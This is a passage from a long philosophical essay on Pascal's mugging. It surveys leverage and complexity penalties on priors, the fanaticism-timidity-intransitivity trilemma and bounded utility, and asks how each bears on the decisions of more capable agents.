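An agent with unbounded utility could still escape the mugger if the probability it gave a promise fell fast enough as the promise grew. Pascal starts out reasoning this way in Bostrom's dialogue, but to continue he needs a reason for the probability to keep falling fast enough, however large the promise becomes.

### Hearing the promise first

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares the mugging to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first, but Pascal does so when he assigns the same probability to every promise. Baumann thinks the probability should instead fall as the promise grows.

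*Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification* formalizes the point. If P(X) is the probability that the mugger will keep a promise of X, Pascal can hold that P(X) × X stays below some negligible amount for every X.

This describes a safe prior without giving a reason to hold it. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* criticizes Baumann for barely arguing against a fixed probability beyond calling it "extremely implausible". *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that a single mechanism, magic, would let the mugger deliver any amount. If he can conjure a billion happy days, a trillion may be no harder. The main uncertainty is then whether he has magic at all, and that does not depend on how much he promises.

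In Hiller and Hasan's continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal picks a formula without a reason for it. He gives the mugger a chance of 1 in 10^6 × (x + 1,000) of delivering x days of bliss, so every promise has an expected value of less than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2^x.

The mugger then introduces his Boss, who guarantees that whenever the mugger offers x days, 2^x colleagues will silently make the same offer. The 2^x offers cancel the 1/2^x, so the terms in Pascal's sum stop shrinking and the total grows without limit. Pascal can make the total finite again by putting 2^x into the denominator of his formula. The mugger asks what reason Pascal has to believe the new formula, other than wanting to keep his wallet.

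### The leverage penalty

In a 2007 comment on *Pascal's Mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for priors to fall as the claimed stakes rise. He proposed that states with many victims have "a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect", instead of assuming that such states are improbable. However many people a world contains, only a few of them can each control what happens to most of the others.

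In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky turned this into a numerical limit. Suppose a world has M people, at most 10 decisions settle each person's fate, and at most 10 people share each decision. Each person then has at most 100 deciders, so there are at most 100M pairs of a decider and a person whose fate they decide. Someone who decides the fate of X people is in X of those pairs, so there are at most 100M/X such deciders. A person picked at random therefore has at most a 100/X chance of being one of them.

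An agent that reasons this way can accept that a vast population exists but doubt that it is the one person in control, since it was far more likely to be one of the crowd. This is the leverage penalty, and it cancels out the size of the promise, because a c/N chance of saving N lives is worth c lives whether N is a thousand or 3^^^^3.

In the toy model, the hypothesis that is k bits long has a prior of 2^−k and puts 2^(k²) lives at stake. The leverage penalty multiplies the prior by 2^−(k²), so the expected number of lives is just 2^−k:

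| Length of hypothesis | Lives at stake | Expected lives, complexity penalty alone | Expected lives, both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 bits | 16 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 5 bits | about 34 million | about 1 million | 1/32 |
| 10 bits | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 1.2 × 10^27 | 1/1,024 |

The best wager is now the one with the shortest hypothesis. It is worth half a life, and it remains the best even if the agent can consider much longer hypotheses. The seven-bit agent would previously have let everyone alive die for an improbable wager, but it now values that wager at less than a hundredth of a life.

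### Why the prior also needs a complexity penalty

The leverage penalty does not work well alone. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that assigns a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3 to the mugger's promise to save 3^^^3 people for five dollars. Paying would then save one life on average, but the agent tries for a better price and asks whether the mugger would save 3^^^3/500 people for a penny. It assigns this a probability of 500/3^^^3, which again comes to one life on average, so it pays the penny.

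The haggling also exposes a mistake in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, which argues that the probability should be inversely proportional to the reward. Its reason is that if the probability fell faster than that, a mugger who could not get $20 for one large reward might still get it by offering 2,000 small rewards for a penny each. But inverse proportionality allows this too. If every promise has an expected value of one dollar, the agent will refuse to pay $20 for the large reward but will pay a penny for each small one.

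With the leverage penalty alone, the agent's expected utility would also fail to converge, because every possible promise would add the same amount to the sum, like the prizes in the St. Petersburg game. Adding a complexity penalty makes the later terms shrink. In the toy model, the sum becomes 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which equals one life. De Blanc's theorem does not rule this out. Its proof requires a kind of computable lower limit that the combined prior lacks, because no computer can work out in general how many people a given program would let the agent affect.

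### An agent that cannot believe the evidence

Yudkowsky himself objects that the leverage penalty seems to make some truths impossible to learn. He calls an agent with this problem a Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

A stranger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. An agent puts the chance of this at about one in a googolplex and declines. A gap then opens in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. The agent still declines, because it would need about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence to change its mind, far more than human senses could take in. Even the chance that its neurons have randomly rearranged themselves to fake the experience is greater than one in a googolplex. The agent can believe that the stranger has astonishing powers, but not that he will save a googolplex lives.

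A few days later, a colleague at the agent's physics institute finds simple equations for dark energy that fit all the telescope data. The equations imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create about a googolplex people. People alive today could prevent this by wiping themselves out, so if the equations are true, people today have influence over about a googolplex lives. The agent therefore has to reject the equations, however simple they are and however well they fit the data.

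This second case is more worrying. An agent that ignores a man with a portal might only miss an opportunity, but one that rejects well-supported physics because of its consequences has a general fault in how it learns.

### How much evidence can overcome

Yudkowsky thinks the problem is less serious for stakes that fit inside the known universe. He supposes, very roughly, that the galaxies within reach could support 10^80 centuries of life. About 10^11 humans have ever lived, for a century or less each. Under the leverage penalty, the prior probability of being among the few who can decide the fate of all the rest is around 10^−68.

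Overcoming a prior improbability of 68 powers of ten takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes send the brain around a megabit every second. If 10^80 centuries of life exist and only 10^11 of them belong to people on Earth, looking around a room is enough to tell someone that they are an Earthling. Most of the improbability comes from being an Earthling. Being one of perhaps 10,000 people who contribute heavily to a project that saves the galaxies is less likely by only a further factor of ten million, or about 23 bits.

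Evidence can overcome the penalty, which answers one of the complaints in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, that the penalty would give humanity only a one-in-trillions chance of being able to do anything about global warming because so many future people will feel the effects. One in a trillion would be the prior, and about 40 bits of evidence would raise it to even odds. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post that defends priors of this kind, also accepts that evidence can sometimes overcome the penalty and that some long shots will remain worth taking.

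A googolplex is different, because nobody's experiences can be distinctive enough. In a population that large, many people would hallucinate a mugger and a burning sky by chance, and they would vastly outnumber anyone who met a real one. Yudkowsky says a century of human experience could favour one hypothesis over another by a factor of at most 10^(10^26), but his assumptions, a megabit per second with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit, give a limit of about 10^(4 × 10^16). An agent that applies the leverage penalty could never come to believe it had more influence than that.

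The agent might still pay. Suppose the mugger claims to control 3^^^3 lives, and the portal is a billion times more likely to appear if he is telling the truth. Seeing the portal raises the probability of his claim from 1/3^^^3 to 10^9/3^^^3. Multiplying by 3^^^3 gives a billion expected lives for five dollars, so the agent would pay while remaining almost certain that he was lying. The expected value would still be a billion lives if he had named 3^^^^3.

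Yudkowsky finds this less foolish than ignoring the portal, but he says he is suspicious of it and nervous about an agent that pays on such odds. The calculation also leaves out the complexity penalty he later recommends. If the mugger's story takes 332 bits to specify, that penalty divides the billion lives by about 10^100, which reduces the offer's value to about 10^−91 lives. The mugger would have to supply roughly 300 more bits of evidence before paying him would save one life on average.

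### Reconsidering the prior

Yudkowsky says that if the sky really opened, he would give the mugger the five dollars and rethink how he had arrived at such a low probability. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a prior of 10^−100 and then sees evidence that favours it by 10^10 to one. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability is about 10^−90. But a well-calibrated person should almost never see evidence that strong for something false. It makes more sense to ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks, or whether the prior was a mistake, than to accept the new probability.

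He compares this to mathematics. Someone might give an unfamiliar theorem a probability of 50%, then hear of a lemma that makes the theorem obvious and raise it to 91%. The person has only worked out more of what their beliefs already implied, which a reasoner with unlimited computing power would have done at the start.

The mugger in Yudkowsky's dialogue tries to exploit this. He argues that if seeing the portal would convince you, you must already give his story at least the probability that you will see such a portal and be right to believe it. That probability may be tiny, but it is far larger than 1/3^^^3, so he says you should pay now. Yudkowsky refuses. He admits that his position is logically incoherent but thinks a reasoner with limited computing power may accept that. He would reconsider only if the mugger actually showed him the evidence.

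He offered the two penalties and this habit of reconsidering as his best idea for a prior that designers could build into an AI. He called the proposal recent and weak, admitted that he had not fully specified when an agent should reconsider, and worried that it might have absurd implications for anthropics, the study of what an observer can infer from its own existence. He first described the problem as "semi-open" and later changed this to "wide-open".

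### Mennen's critique

In December 2017 Alex Mennen argued that a leverage penalty is not why people refuse the mugger, and that it should not be why an ideal agent refuses either. He tests what people really believe with a side bet. Suppose the mugger opens the sky and adds that, if he is telling the truth about the 3^^^3 lives, some unlikely claim X is also true. Someone later offers you a bet on X at good odds. Most people would think they had learned something useful about X, but a person who still gave the mugger a probability of about 1/3^^^3 would think they had learned nothing.

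Mennen also rejects the excuse of limited computing power. The lemma changes someone's mind as soon as they think of it, without any observation, so merely imagining the portal should have the same effect. He gives an example in which the portal would raise the mugger's credibility to 1 in 1,000, and the chance of seeing a portal is about 10^−12. The probability that the mugger is honest must then already be at least

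10^−12 × 1/1,000 = 10^−15

which is more than enough to make an agent with unbounded utility pay for 3^^^3 lives.

The inequality follows from the ordinary rules of probability, so Mennen is right that an agent cannot consistently refuse to pay because the mugger's claim is too improbable and then believe him after seeing the portal. Yudkowsky's habit of reconsidering lets the agent do both, but only by tolerating an inconsistency it already knows about. Mennen concludes that people refuse because there is a limit to how much they value any outcome.

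His other argument concerns an agent that chooses a policy before finding out what situation it is in. Suppose that there are 3^^^3 copies of the agent, and that a being with the mugger's powers will approach one of them and kill all the rest if that copy refuses to pay. All the copies follow the same policy, so it does not matter which one the being approaches. The leverage penalty therefore does not apply, because no coincidence is involved, and a policy of paying seems to protect 3^^^3 lives.

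A commenter replied that the agent should also count the copies that meet impostors. If one copy in a million does, a policy of paying loses five dollars to impostors for every million copies. This loss grows in proportion to the number of copies, as does the number of lives at stake, so the number of copies again cancels out. For an agent that values a life at $5 million, paying is the better policy only if the world with the real being is more than a trillionth as probable as the world with the impostors. Mennen agreed that this seemed correct. The reply depends on a fixed share of the copies meeting impostors. If that condition holds, it gives the agent much the same protection as the leverage penalty without changing its prior.

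### Changing the decision instead of the probability

Mowshowitz (2017), in *Pascal's Muggle Pays*, also focuses on the agent's policy. He calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack" that people adopted because they took the utility function as fixed and so had to change something else to avoid paying. He thinks the stranger's chance of being honest is far above one in a googolplex, but he would still refuse at first because paying encourages muggers. Robbers carry guns rather than bananas because people hand over their money at gunpoint.

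Mowshowitz would pay the mugger five dollars if the mugger first opened the sky. Anyone who can do that has gone to much more than five dollars' worth of trouble and could get money in easier ways, so they would gain nothing by lying. Paying only after such a display also doesn't invite ordinary fraud.

But an expected-value calculation also counts the harm that fraud does. A commenter pointed out that, without a leverage penalty, a tiny chance of saving 3^^^3 people outweighs any number of real muggings that the policy might attract. Mowshowitz answered that his decision is also tied to those of similar agents in other worlds, including any that the mugger might save, so the stakes on his side are enormous too. He added, however, that before meeting the mugger he considers genuine offers so unlikely that he doesn't expect to gain much from them. His policy therefore still depends on a prior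 very similar to the one he criticizes.

### What capability changes

If the leverage penalty is right, the argument that capability increases exposure loses its third premise. An agent that can think of larger numbers does not then find better wagers, and one that follows expected value more strictly does not give up more for them. An agent's exposure depends instead on how strongly the evidence supports a claim, after allowing for the length of the hypothesis. A mugger would have to provide stronger evidence to get more money, because naming a larger number would no longer help.

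A more capable agent should be better at judging portals, which supports the view that capability protects. But an agent that overestimates the strength of the evidence a thousandfold will also value the offer a thousand times too highly. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend warns Pascal that confusing a probability of 10^−19 with one of 10^−16 can make a bad deal look good. Even errors that are equally likely in both directions raise the estimates on average. For example, the mean of 10^−16, 10^−15 and 10^−14 is about 3.7 × 10^−15, well above the middle value.

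Yudkowsky's reason for letting an agent reconsider its prior is also weaker for more capable agents. He excuses the inconsistency because people cannot work out everything their beliefs imply. A very capable reasoner could imagine the portal, calculate how it would respond and notice that this response conflicts with its present probabilities. It would then have to choose between believing the mugger too easily and never believing him.

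### A fact about the world or a patch

Hanson's argument gives the leverage penalty a better justification than a wish to avoid paying the mugger. In any finite world where a limited number of decisions settle each person's fate, very few people can decide the fate of a vast number of others. An agent that ignored this would overestimate how many people have such influence.

Yudkowsky also describes a hypothetical reality in which the combined prior would match the true frequencies. Every possible computer program would exist as a universe, with a share of reality that halved for each extra bit in the program, and each universe would divide its share equally among its parts. The example shows that the two penalties are consistent with each other, though he still finds the combination somewhat unnatural. One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* called it a clumsy patch over two theories, at least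 one of which must be wrong.

The counting argument has gaps that give this criticism some force. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* observes that it fails if there are infinitely many people. If they are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the first person could control the fate of the first million, the second that of the next million, and so on. Everyone would then control the fate of a million people, but each person's fate would be controlled by only one person. Yudkowsky suggests that infinity may be the problem, but an agent can hardly rule out an infinite universe just because its prior would stop working there.

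The leverage penalty also gives little protection when many decisions each make a tiny difference to the same person. A second commenter imagines a being who runs a long series of simulated worlds and makes an offer to a few people in each. For five dollars, he will keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex worlds. Perhaps one person in a billion receives the offer, so having this much influence is not especially rare, and the penalty hardly lowers the probability that the offer is genuine. An agent that adds up the specks would still pay the five dollars.

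The penalty also has to count the same thing the agent values. Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal more days of his own life, which does not require Pascal to have an unusual position among other people. Yudkowsky's broader version, which counts links in a chain of causes instead of people, might cover this case, because one evening would decide what happened on an enormous number of later days. It would not cover a mugger who promised one person a single moment of joy worth 3^^^^3 ordinary lives, if the agent's utility function allowed such a moment.

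A careful reasoner would therefore have some doubt about the penalty, and even slight doubt is enough for the mugging to work again. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that only the complexity penalty is correct. For a 332-bit story about a googolplex lives, this doubt alone puts the probability at about 10^−106. Multiplying by a googolplex gives 10^(10^100 − 106) expected lives, still far more than the agent could save in any other way.

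Yudkowsky argues that an agent cannot use its general fallibility to raise the probability of every statement, because the probabilities would then add up to more than one. This is a good reply to someone who wants to give every statement the same minimum probability, but it does not stop an agent from averaging a prior that includes the leverage penalty with one that does not. If each prior adds up to one, so does their average. To stay safe at any stakes, the agent would have to be certain that the leverage penalty is correct, or have a defence that does not depend on its probabilities.

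## Whether accepting such wagers is a mistake

An agent needs such a defence only if accepting the wagers is a mistake. Saying that a tiny probability has "captured" a reasoner assumes that the reasoner has made an error. People who accept fanaticism deny that it is an error, and much of their case is that the wagers are hard to refuse consistently.

### Fifty thousand attractive trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a person on their deathbed to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of only 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999^2, and continues in the same way, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. An hour later the person has made 50,000 trades:

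| Trades made | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | about 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | about 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

A person who makes every trade almost certainly dies that night. Yet no single trade looks foolish, because each offers ten times as much life for a very slightly lower chance of getting it. Pascal's mugger in effect asks the person to swap the first ticket directly for the last.

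Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking gambles must be fanatical, timid or non-transitive. A fanatical theory ranks a ticket like the last one above the first. On a timid theory, at least one trade is not an improvement, because sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability. On a non-transitive theory, every trade is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first.

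The proof does not depend on the particular numbers in the devil's offers. If timidity is false, a larger payoff can always make up for a slight enough fall in probability. A finite series of such trades, each an improvement on the last, can therefore lead from any sure good to a gamble with any chance of success above zero, however small. If "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than the sure good, and fanaticism follows.

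Bounded utility and probability discounting are both forms of timidity. Ordinary risk aversion may not be enough to avoid fanaticism, even when it takes an agent far from expected value. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, a chance p of a payoff y is worth r(p) × u(y), where u is utility and a cautious agent's r(p) can be much smaller than p. If r(p) were p², the agent would treat one chance in a million as one in a trillion. A mugger could still persuade the agent by offering a million times as much utility, unless utility were bounded.

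Giving up transitivity can expose an agent to a money pump. If the agent approved of every trade but also preferred the first ticket to the last, it would pay the devil to start again. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside and compare the drawbacks of the other two.

### The cost of turning down a trade

Timidity can seem reasonable when the payoff at risk is already enormous. Beckstead and Thomas reply with a case in which the agent risks very little. In their example, a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid agent might think this no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large.

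Suppose engineers alter the machine so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people otherwise. The change gives a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many people and a 0.1% chance of saving one person fewer. That looks like a clear improvement, and the engineers can make similar changes repeatedly. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Unless the timid agent gives up transitivity, it has to reject one of the changes.

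*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) offers several arguments that do not assume expected value theory. One resembles the devil's trades and relies on transitivity and a principle of minimal trade-offs, under which a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for some fixed proportional cut in probability. Wilkinson admits that an opponent may find it easier to reject the trade-offs principle than to accept fanaticism.

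He therefore adds an argument about scale. Its main premise is that multiplying every payoff in two gambles by the same number should not change their ranking. Suppose an agent would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives, however large. It might still give up saving one life for a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion. But it would refuse that gamble if every payoff were multiplied by 1,000, so its choices depend on scale.

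The agent could avoid this by refusing to give up even the smallest sure benefit for a one-in-a-million chance of any payoff. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as one likes, where no payoff at the lower probability is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson finds such a jump absurd.

An agent with bounded utility would reject the premise about scale, while one that ignored probabilities below a threshold would accept the jump. Wilkinson defends the premise by arguing that, if we are measuring moral value, the thousandth life saved adds as much as the first. An opponent can agree that each life adds the same value but deny that this determines how much risk to take to save lives. Expected utility theory allows this, because utility need not be proportional to the good at stake.

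### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

A more serious charge is that timid agents must let events they cannot affect decide what they do. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a distant galaxy. To put numbers on their example, suppose that a timid agent thinks a 50.1% chance of a billion happy people existing is no worse than a 50% chance of any larger number. It must choose between two projects nearby, and their success happens to line up with the state of a galaxy it cannot reach:

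| | 50% chance | 0.1% chance | 49.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the distant galaxy, whatever the agent does | 1 billion | 0 | 0 |
| People created by the small project | 0 | 1 billion | 0 |
| People created by the large project | 10^24 | 0 | 0 |

The large project is 500 times as likely to succeed as the small one and would create a million billion times as many people. But if the agent counts everyone, the small project leads to a 50.1% chance of a billion people and the large project to a 50% chance of a greater number, so the agent cannot judge the large project better.

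The argument relies on separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected events to both options never changes which is better. It also relies on transitivity and on the claim that a much higher chance of many more happy lives is better than a much lower chance of fewer. A defender of timidity would reject separability.

Wilkinson makes a similar charge that doesn't depend on any link between the distant events and the agent's gamble. He relies on stochastic dominance, a principle that even many critics of expected utility theory accept. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level.

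Suppose an agent must choose between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a huge number. It cares about the total value of the world's history, and is very unsure how good or bad life was in ancient Egypt. Saving one life brings the total up to a given level only if the world would otherwise have fallen short of that level by one life or less. If the agent's uncertainty is spread widely enough, the chance of that might be under 1 in 10,000. The gamble brings the total up to that level if it pays off and the world would otherwise have fallen short by any amount up to the payoff. If there is a 50% chance of such a shortfall, the gamble raises the chance of reaching the level by about 1 in 2,000, which is more than saving one life does.

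For this to hold at every level, the agent's uncertainty must have heavy tails, so that extremely good and bad histories keep enough probability. Some distributions meet this condition, and an agent with one of them must prefer the gamble, by stochastic dominance, even if it would not prefer it with Egypt left out. Its choice therefore depends on how much it knows about ancient Egypt.

Wilkinson extends the argument to the Indus Valley civilization, about which historians know even less. An agent could spend years learning exactly how good life was there. If it is not fanatical, it may know in advance that it would not prefer the gamble whatever it learned, yet stochastic dominance requires it to prefer the gamble until it has done the research.

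This version has two premises besides stochastic dominance. Under background independence, adding a known amount of value to every outcome does not change how options rank. Under a reflection principle, an agent that would reach the same verdict whatever it learned should reach that verdict now. Many agents with bounded utility would reject background independence, because further gains count for less in a world that is already very good. Wilkinson thinks this makes matters worse, since their choices would depend on what actually happened in Egypt as well as on what they know about it.

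### Tarsney's case against always refusing

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues against the view that rationality requires people to refuse to trade a sure benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. He points out that most real decisions slightly change a probability that is not itself small. For example, a voter's candidate usually has a fair chance of winning already, and the vote raises it very slightly. Someone who objects to the first kind of gamble should presumably object to this kind too.

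Suppose an agent always prefers one extra year of happy life for certain to a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning a short life into a longer one, however much longer. It starts with 1,001 years for certain. One ball will be drawn from a lottery machine that holds 1,000 numbered balls. Someone offers the agent an extra year whichever ball is drawn, but will take away 1,001 years if it is ball number 1. The agent accepts. It then accepts the same offer for ball number 2, and so on through all 1,000. Whichever ball is drawn, the agent gains 1,000 years and loses 1,001, so it now has 1,000 years for certain, one fewer than it started with.

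Tarsney's premises are weaker than Wilkinson's: an agent should not have circular preferences, it should prefer a better sure outcome to a worse one, and any outcome could be at least slightly better or worse. He thinks an opponent would most plausibly reject the first premise. If the agent ignored only changes in probability below 10^−15, the circle might need a quadrillion steps, and few people could exploit a circle that long.

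The argument does not show that anyone should pay Pascal's mugger. An agent with bounded utility can satisfy all three premises and still prefer a sure good to a tiny chance of anything better. Tarsney derives a weak form of fanaticism only by also assuming that preferences must be transitive and that the agent must be able to compare every pair of gambles, which he doubts. He prefers a middle position, on which an agent need not rank a sure good above or below a long shot. Such an agent could accept most of the lottery trades and refuse the last, because its earlier choices would by then have committed it to a ranking.

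### Problems for fanaticism

The simplest objection is that fanaticism seems absurd. Tarsney gives the example of choosing between 100 years of good life and a gamble that offers a one-in-a-googol chance of a better life, and instant death otherwise. Most people would take the 100 years, however good the better life was.

Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings are good reasons to distrust the feeling that small chances don't matter. But his own argument about trade-offs relies on people's judgments of gambles at arbitrarily low probabilities, so the same evidence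 weakens its premise.

Fanaticism also conflicts with the principle that an option better than every possible outcome of a gamble is better than the gamble itself. Lin's St. Petersburg ticket violated this principle, and Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatical agents have the same problem even if they do not maximize expected utility. If fanaticism is true, then for any payoff there is a second payoff so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than getting the first for certain, a third so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. A gamble with a 1/2 chance of the second payoff, a 1/4 chance of the third, and so on is therefore better than every payoff it can yield.

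A defender of fanaticism can restrict the principle to gambles with finitely many prizes, where it causes no contradiction. Beckstead and Thomas still count the conflict as a serious drawback, because the timid theories they examine avoid it.

Another objection to accepting such wagers involves infinite payoffs. If a tiny chance of some vast finite good is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite good is presumably better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that nobody can create infinite value. They could use their resources to build a utopia, but if they were fanatical, they would probably spend nearly everything on research into creating infinite value, and would continue even as they became more certain that it would fail.

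### Whether the arguments from distant events are consistent

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) finds that the principles behind the arguments from distant events lead to contradictions. Its case against separability uses a version of the St. Petersburg game called W, which creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Two other lotteries, X and Y, have the same probabilities but create one fewer life in each outcome. W is better than either by stochastic dominance. If separability holds, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than playing X here and Y there.

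But an extra coin flip can link the lotteries. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles. Each lottery still has the right probabilities, and together X and Y always create twice as many lives as W. Two copies of W also create twice as many, so they would have to be better than an option with identical results.

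Russell also shows that the reflection principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley uses both to support fanaticism, so its premises cannot all be true.

If separability applies only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, it no longer leads to this contradiction. It then supports fanaticism, given stochastic dominance and the assumption that a good enough change in one place can make up for a loss in another. Russell questions the restricted principle, since the idea that distant events are irrelevant supports the unrestricted one equally well.

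Someone who rejects fanaticism can keep both reflection and unrestricted separability, for example by giving nearby and distant events separate bounded utilities and adding them. The drawback is that a distant galaxy could become so good that no further improvement there would make up for a large loss here. Russell finds every consistent position strange and does not choose between them.

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts that the unrestricted principle fails and proposes a restricted one that covers only unaffected events whose value is statistically independent of the agent's options. The restricted principle does not apply to Russell's example, because the same coin decides what happens here and in the distant galaxy. What happened in ancient Egypt is normally independent of a gamble taken today, so the principle covers it. Together with stochastic dominance, the restricted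 principle still implies fanaticism, and Wilkinson knows of no contradiction that follows from it.

The restriction is less arbitrary than Russell's, because an agent learns nothing about its own gamble by learning about an independent event. But Wilkinson also shows that the principle rules out nearly all risk aversion, even at ordinary odds. It would generally require someone to give up a certainty of saving 10 lives for a half chance of saving 21. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to save the 10 therefore has a reason, unrelated to tiny probabilities, to reject the principle.

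### Doing without a formal theory

A different response is to stop expecting a formal theory to cover these cases. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (Schwitzgebel 2024) adds this as a fourth option to the trilemma. Schwitzgebel regards formal decision theory as a model of rational choice that is useful for some decisions and misleading for others, much as physicists use both quantum mechanics and general relativity although nobody has fully reconciled them. Many decision theorists already accept that expected utility breaks down in the St. Petersburg game. Schwitzgebel thinks it also breaks down below some vague level of probability, which he declines to specify exactly, and that people may reasonably ignore its results there.

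In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Chappell objects that this does not escape the trilemma. Any set of dispositions that covered all the devil's offers would be fanatical, timid or non-transitive, whether or not anyone wrote it down as a formula. If no answer to the offers is reasonable, the problem lies with rational choice itself, and avoiding formal theories will not help.

Schwitzgebel answers that a person need not decide in advance how to respond to every offer. One choice might be the most reasonable even if nobody can identify it now. Someone who met the devil would also have to rethink much else, including whether a being that lived for so many years would still be the same person.

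This reply is sensible for people, who will never receive the offers and can postpone thinking about them. It supports their refusal to pay a mugger just because a calculation favors paying. But Chappell is right about any agent that faces the whole series, because it will have to accept or refuse each trade, and its choices will fit one of the three patterns. The reply also gives little guidance to someone designing an agent that must follow an explicit rule.

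### What an agent's choices can reveal

If fanaticism is correct, greater exposure can be a sign of better reasoning, because an agent that considers longer hypotheses can find good wagers that others miss. If a timid theory is correct, accepting these wagers is a mistake, and an agent that finds more of them and follows its expected-value rule more strictly will make that mistake more often. On Tarsney's middle view, two equally capable agents could reasonably make opposite choices.

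The outcomes of these wagers can't show whether accepting them is a mistake either, because a fanatic will almost always lose even if its decision rule is right. Suppose an agent accepts 1,000 independent wagers a day, each with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of paying off. Over a million years, it would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of winning even once.

Fanaticism is the view that, for any fixed nonzero probability, some payoff is large enough to justify the wager. It does not imply that an agent should pay every mugger, because the probability of receiving the payoff may fall as the promised amount grows. Even a fanatic would turn down the usual mugger if their prior included both a leverage penalty and a complexity penalty.

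Varying the wager is more informative. If an agent offers more money when the mugger changes "googol" to "googolplex" without new evidence, its probabilities are not falling as fast as the stakes rise. Someone who accepts Hanson's argument for the leverage penalty would call that an error even if fanaticism is true. If the agent's probabilities fall fast enough but it still accepts a long shot for which it has good evidence, whether it has made a mistake depends only on whether fanaticism is true.

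## Bounded utility

Bounded utility protects an agent from the largest promises even if the agent's probabilities do not fall as the promises grow. Suppose an agent gives the present state of the world a utility of zero and no outcome has a utility above B. A wager that pays off with probability p can then add at most p × B to the agent's expected utility, whatever the mugger promises.

One function with a limit is

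u(x) = B(1 − e^(−x/c))

where x is the number of lives saved, e is about 2.718 and c determines how soon the curve levels off. If B is 1,000 and c is a billion lives, the function gives these values:

| Lives saved | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1 |
| 1 billion | about 632 |
| 10 billion | about 999.95 |

The utility curve starts almost straight, so saving two million lives is worth almost exactly twice as much as saving one million. It then bends and is nearly flat beyond ten billion lives. Saving more lives is always better, but saving 3^^^^3 lives gains less than 0.05 units of utility over saving ten billion.

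At the start of the curve, each life adds B/c units, so for a wager with a tiny probability p the agent would give up at most about p × c lives. B does not affect this limit, because doubling B doubles every utility and changes no choices. If c is a billion and p is 10^−15, the limit is a millionth of a life, so an agent that values a life at $5 million would pay the mugger up to $5. If p were 10^−20, it would pay at most 0.005 cents, however many lives the mugger named.

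In the toy model, a cap of 1,000 units, with one unit for each life saved, makes the three-bit hypothesis the best wager:

| Length of hypothesis | Probability | Lives at stake | Utility with the cap | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 512 | 512 | 64 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 65,536 | 1,000 | 62.5 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | about 34 million | 1,000 | about 31 |
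| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 1,000 | about 1 |

Once a hypothesis is four bits long, each extra bit halves its probability without adding to the utility, so an agent that can consider longer hypotheses gains nothing by acting on them.

### The argument from the axioms

Defenders of bounded utility argue that the usual axioms of expected utility theory already require a bound once they cover gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, so the bound is not just an ad hoc fix for Pascal's mugging.

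*Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) credits Karl Menger with first seeing, in 1934, that utility must be bounded to avoid the St. Petersburg paradox, and Kenneth Arrow with a general theorem in 1970. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) argues that Menger was wrong because he relied on a questionable step in Daniel Bernoulli's original calculation, but later proofs do not need that step.

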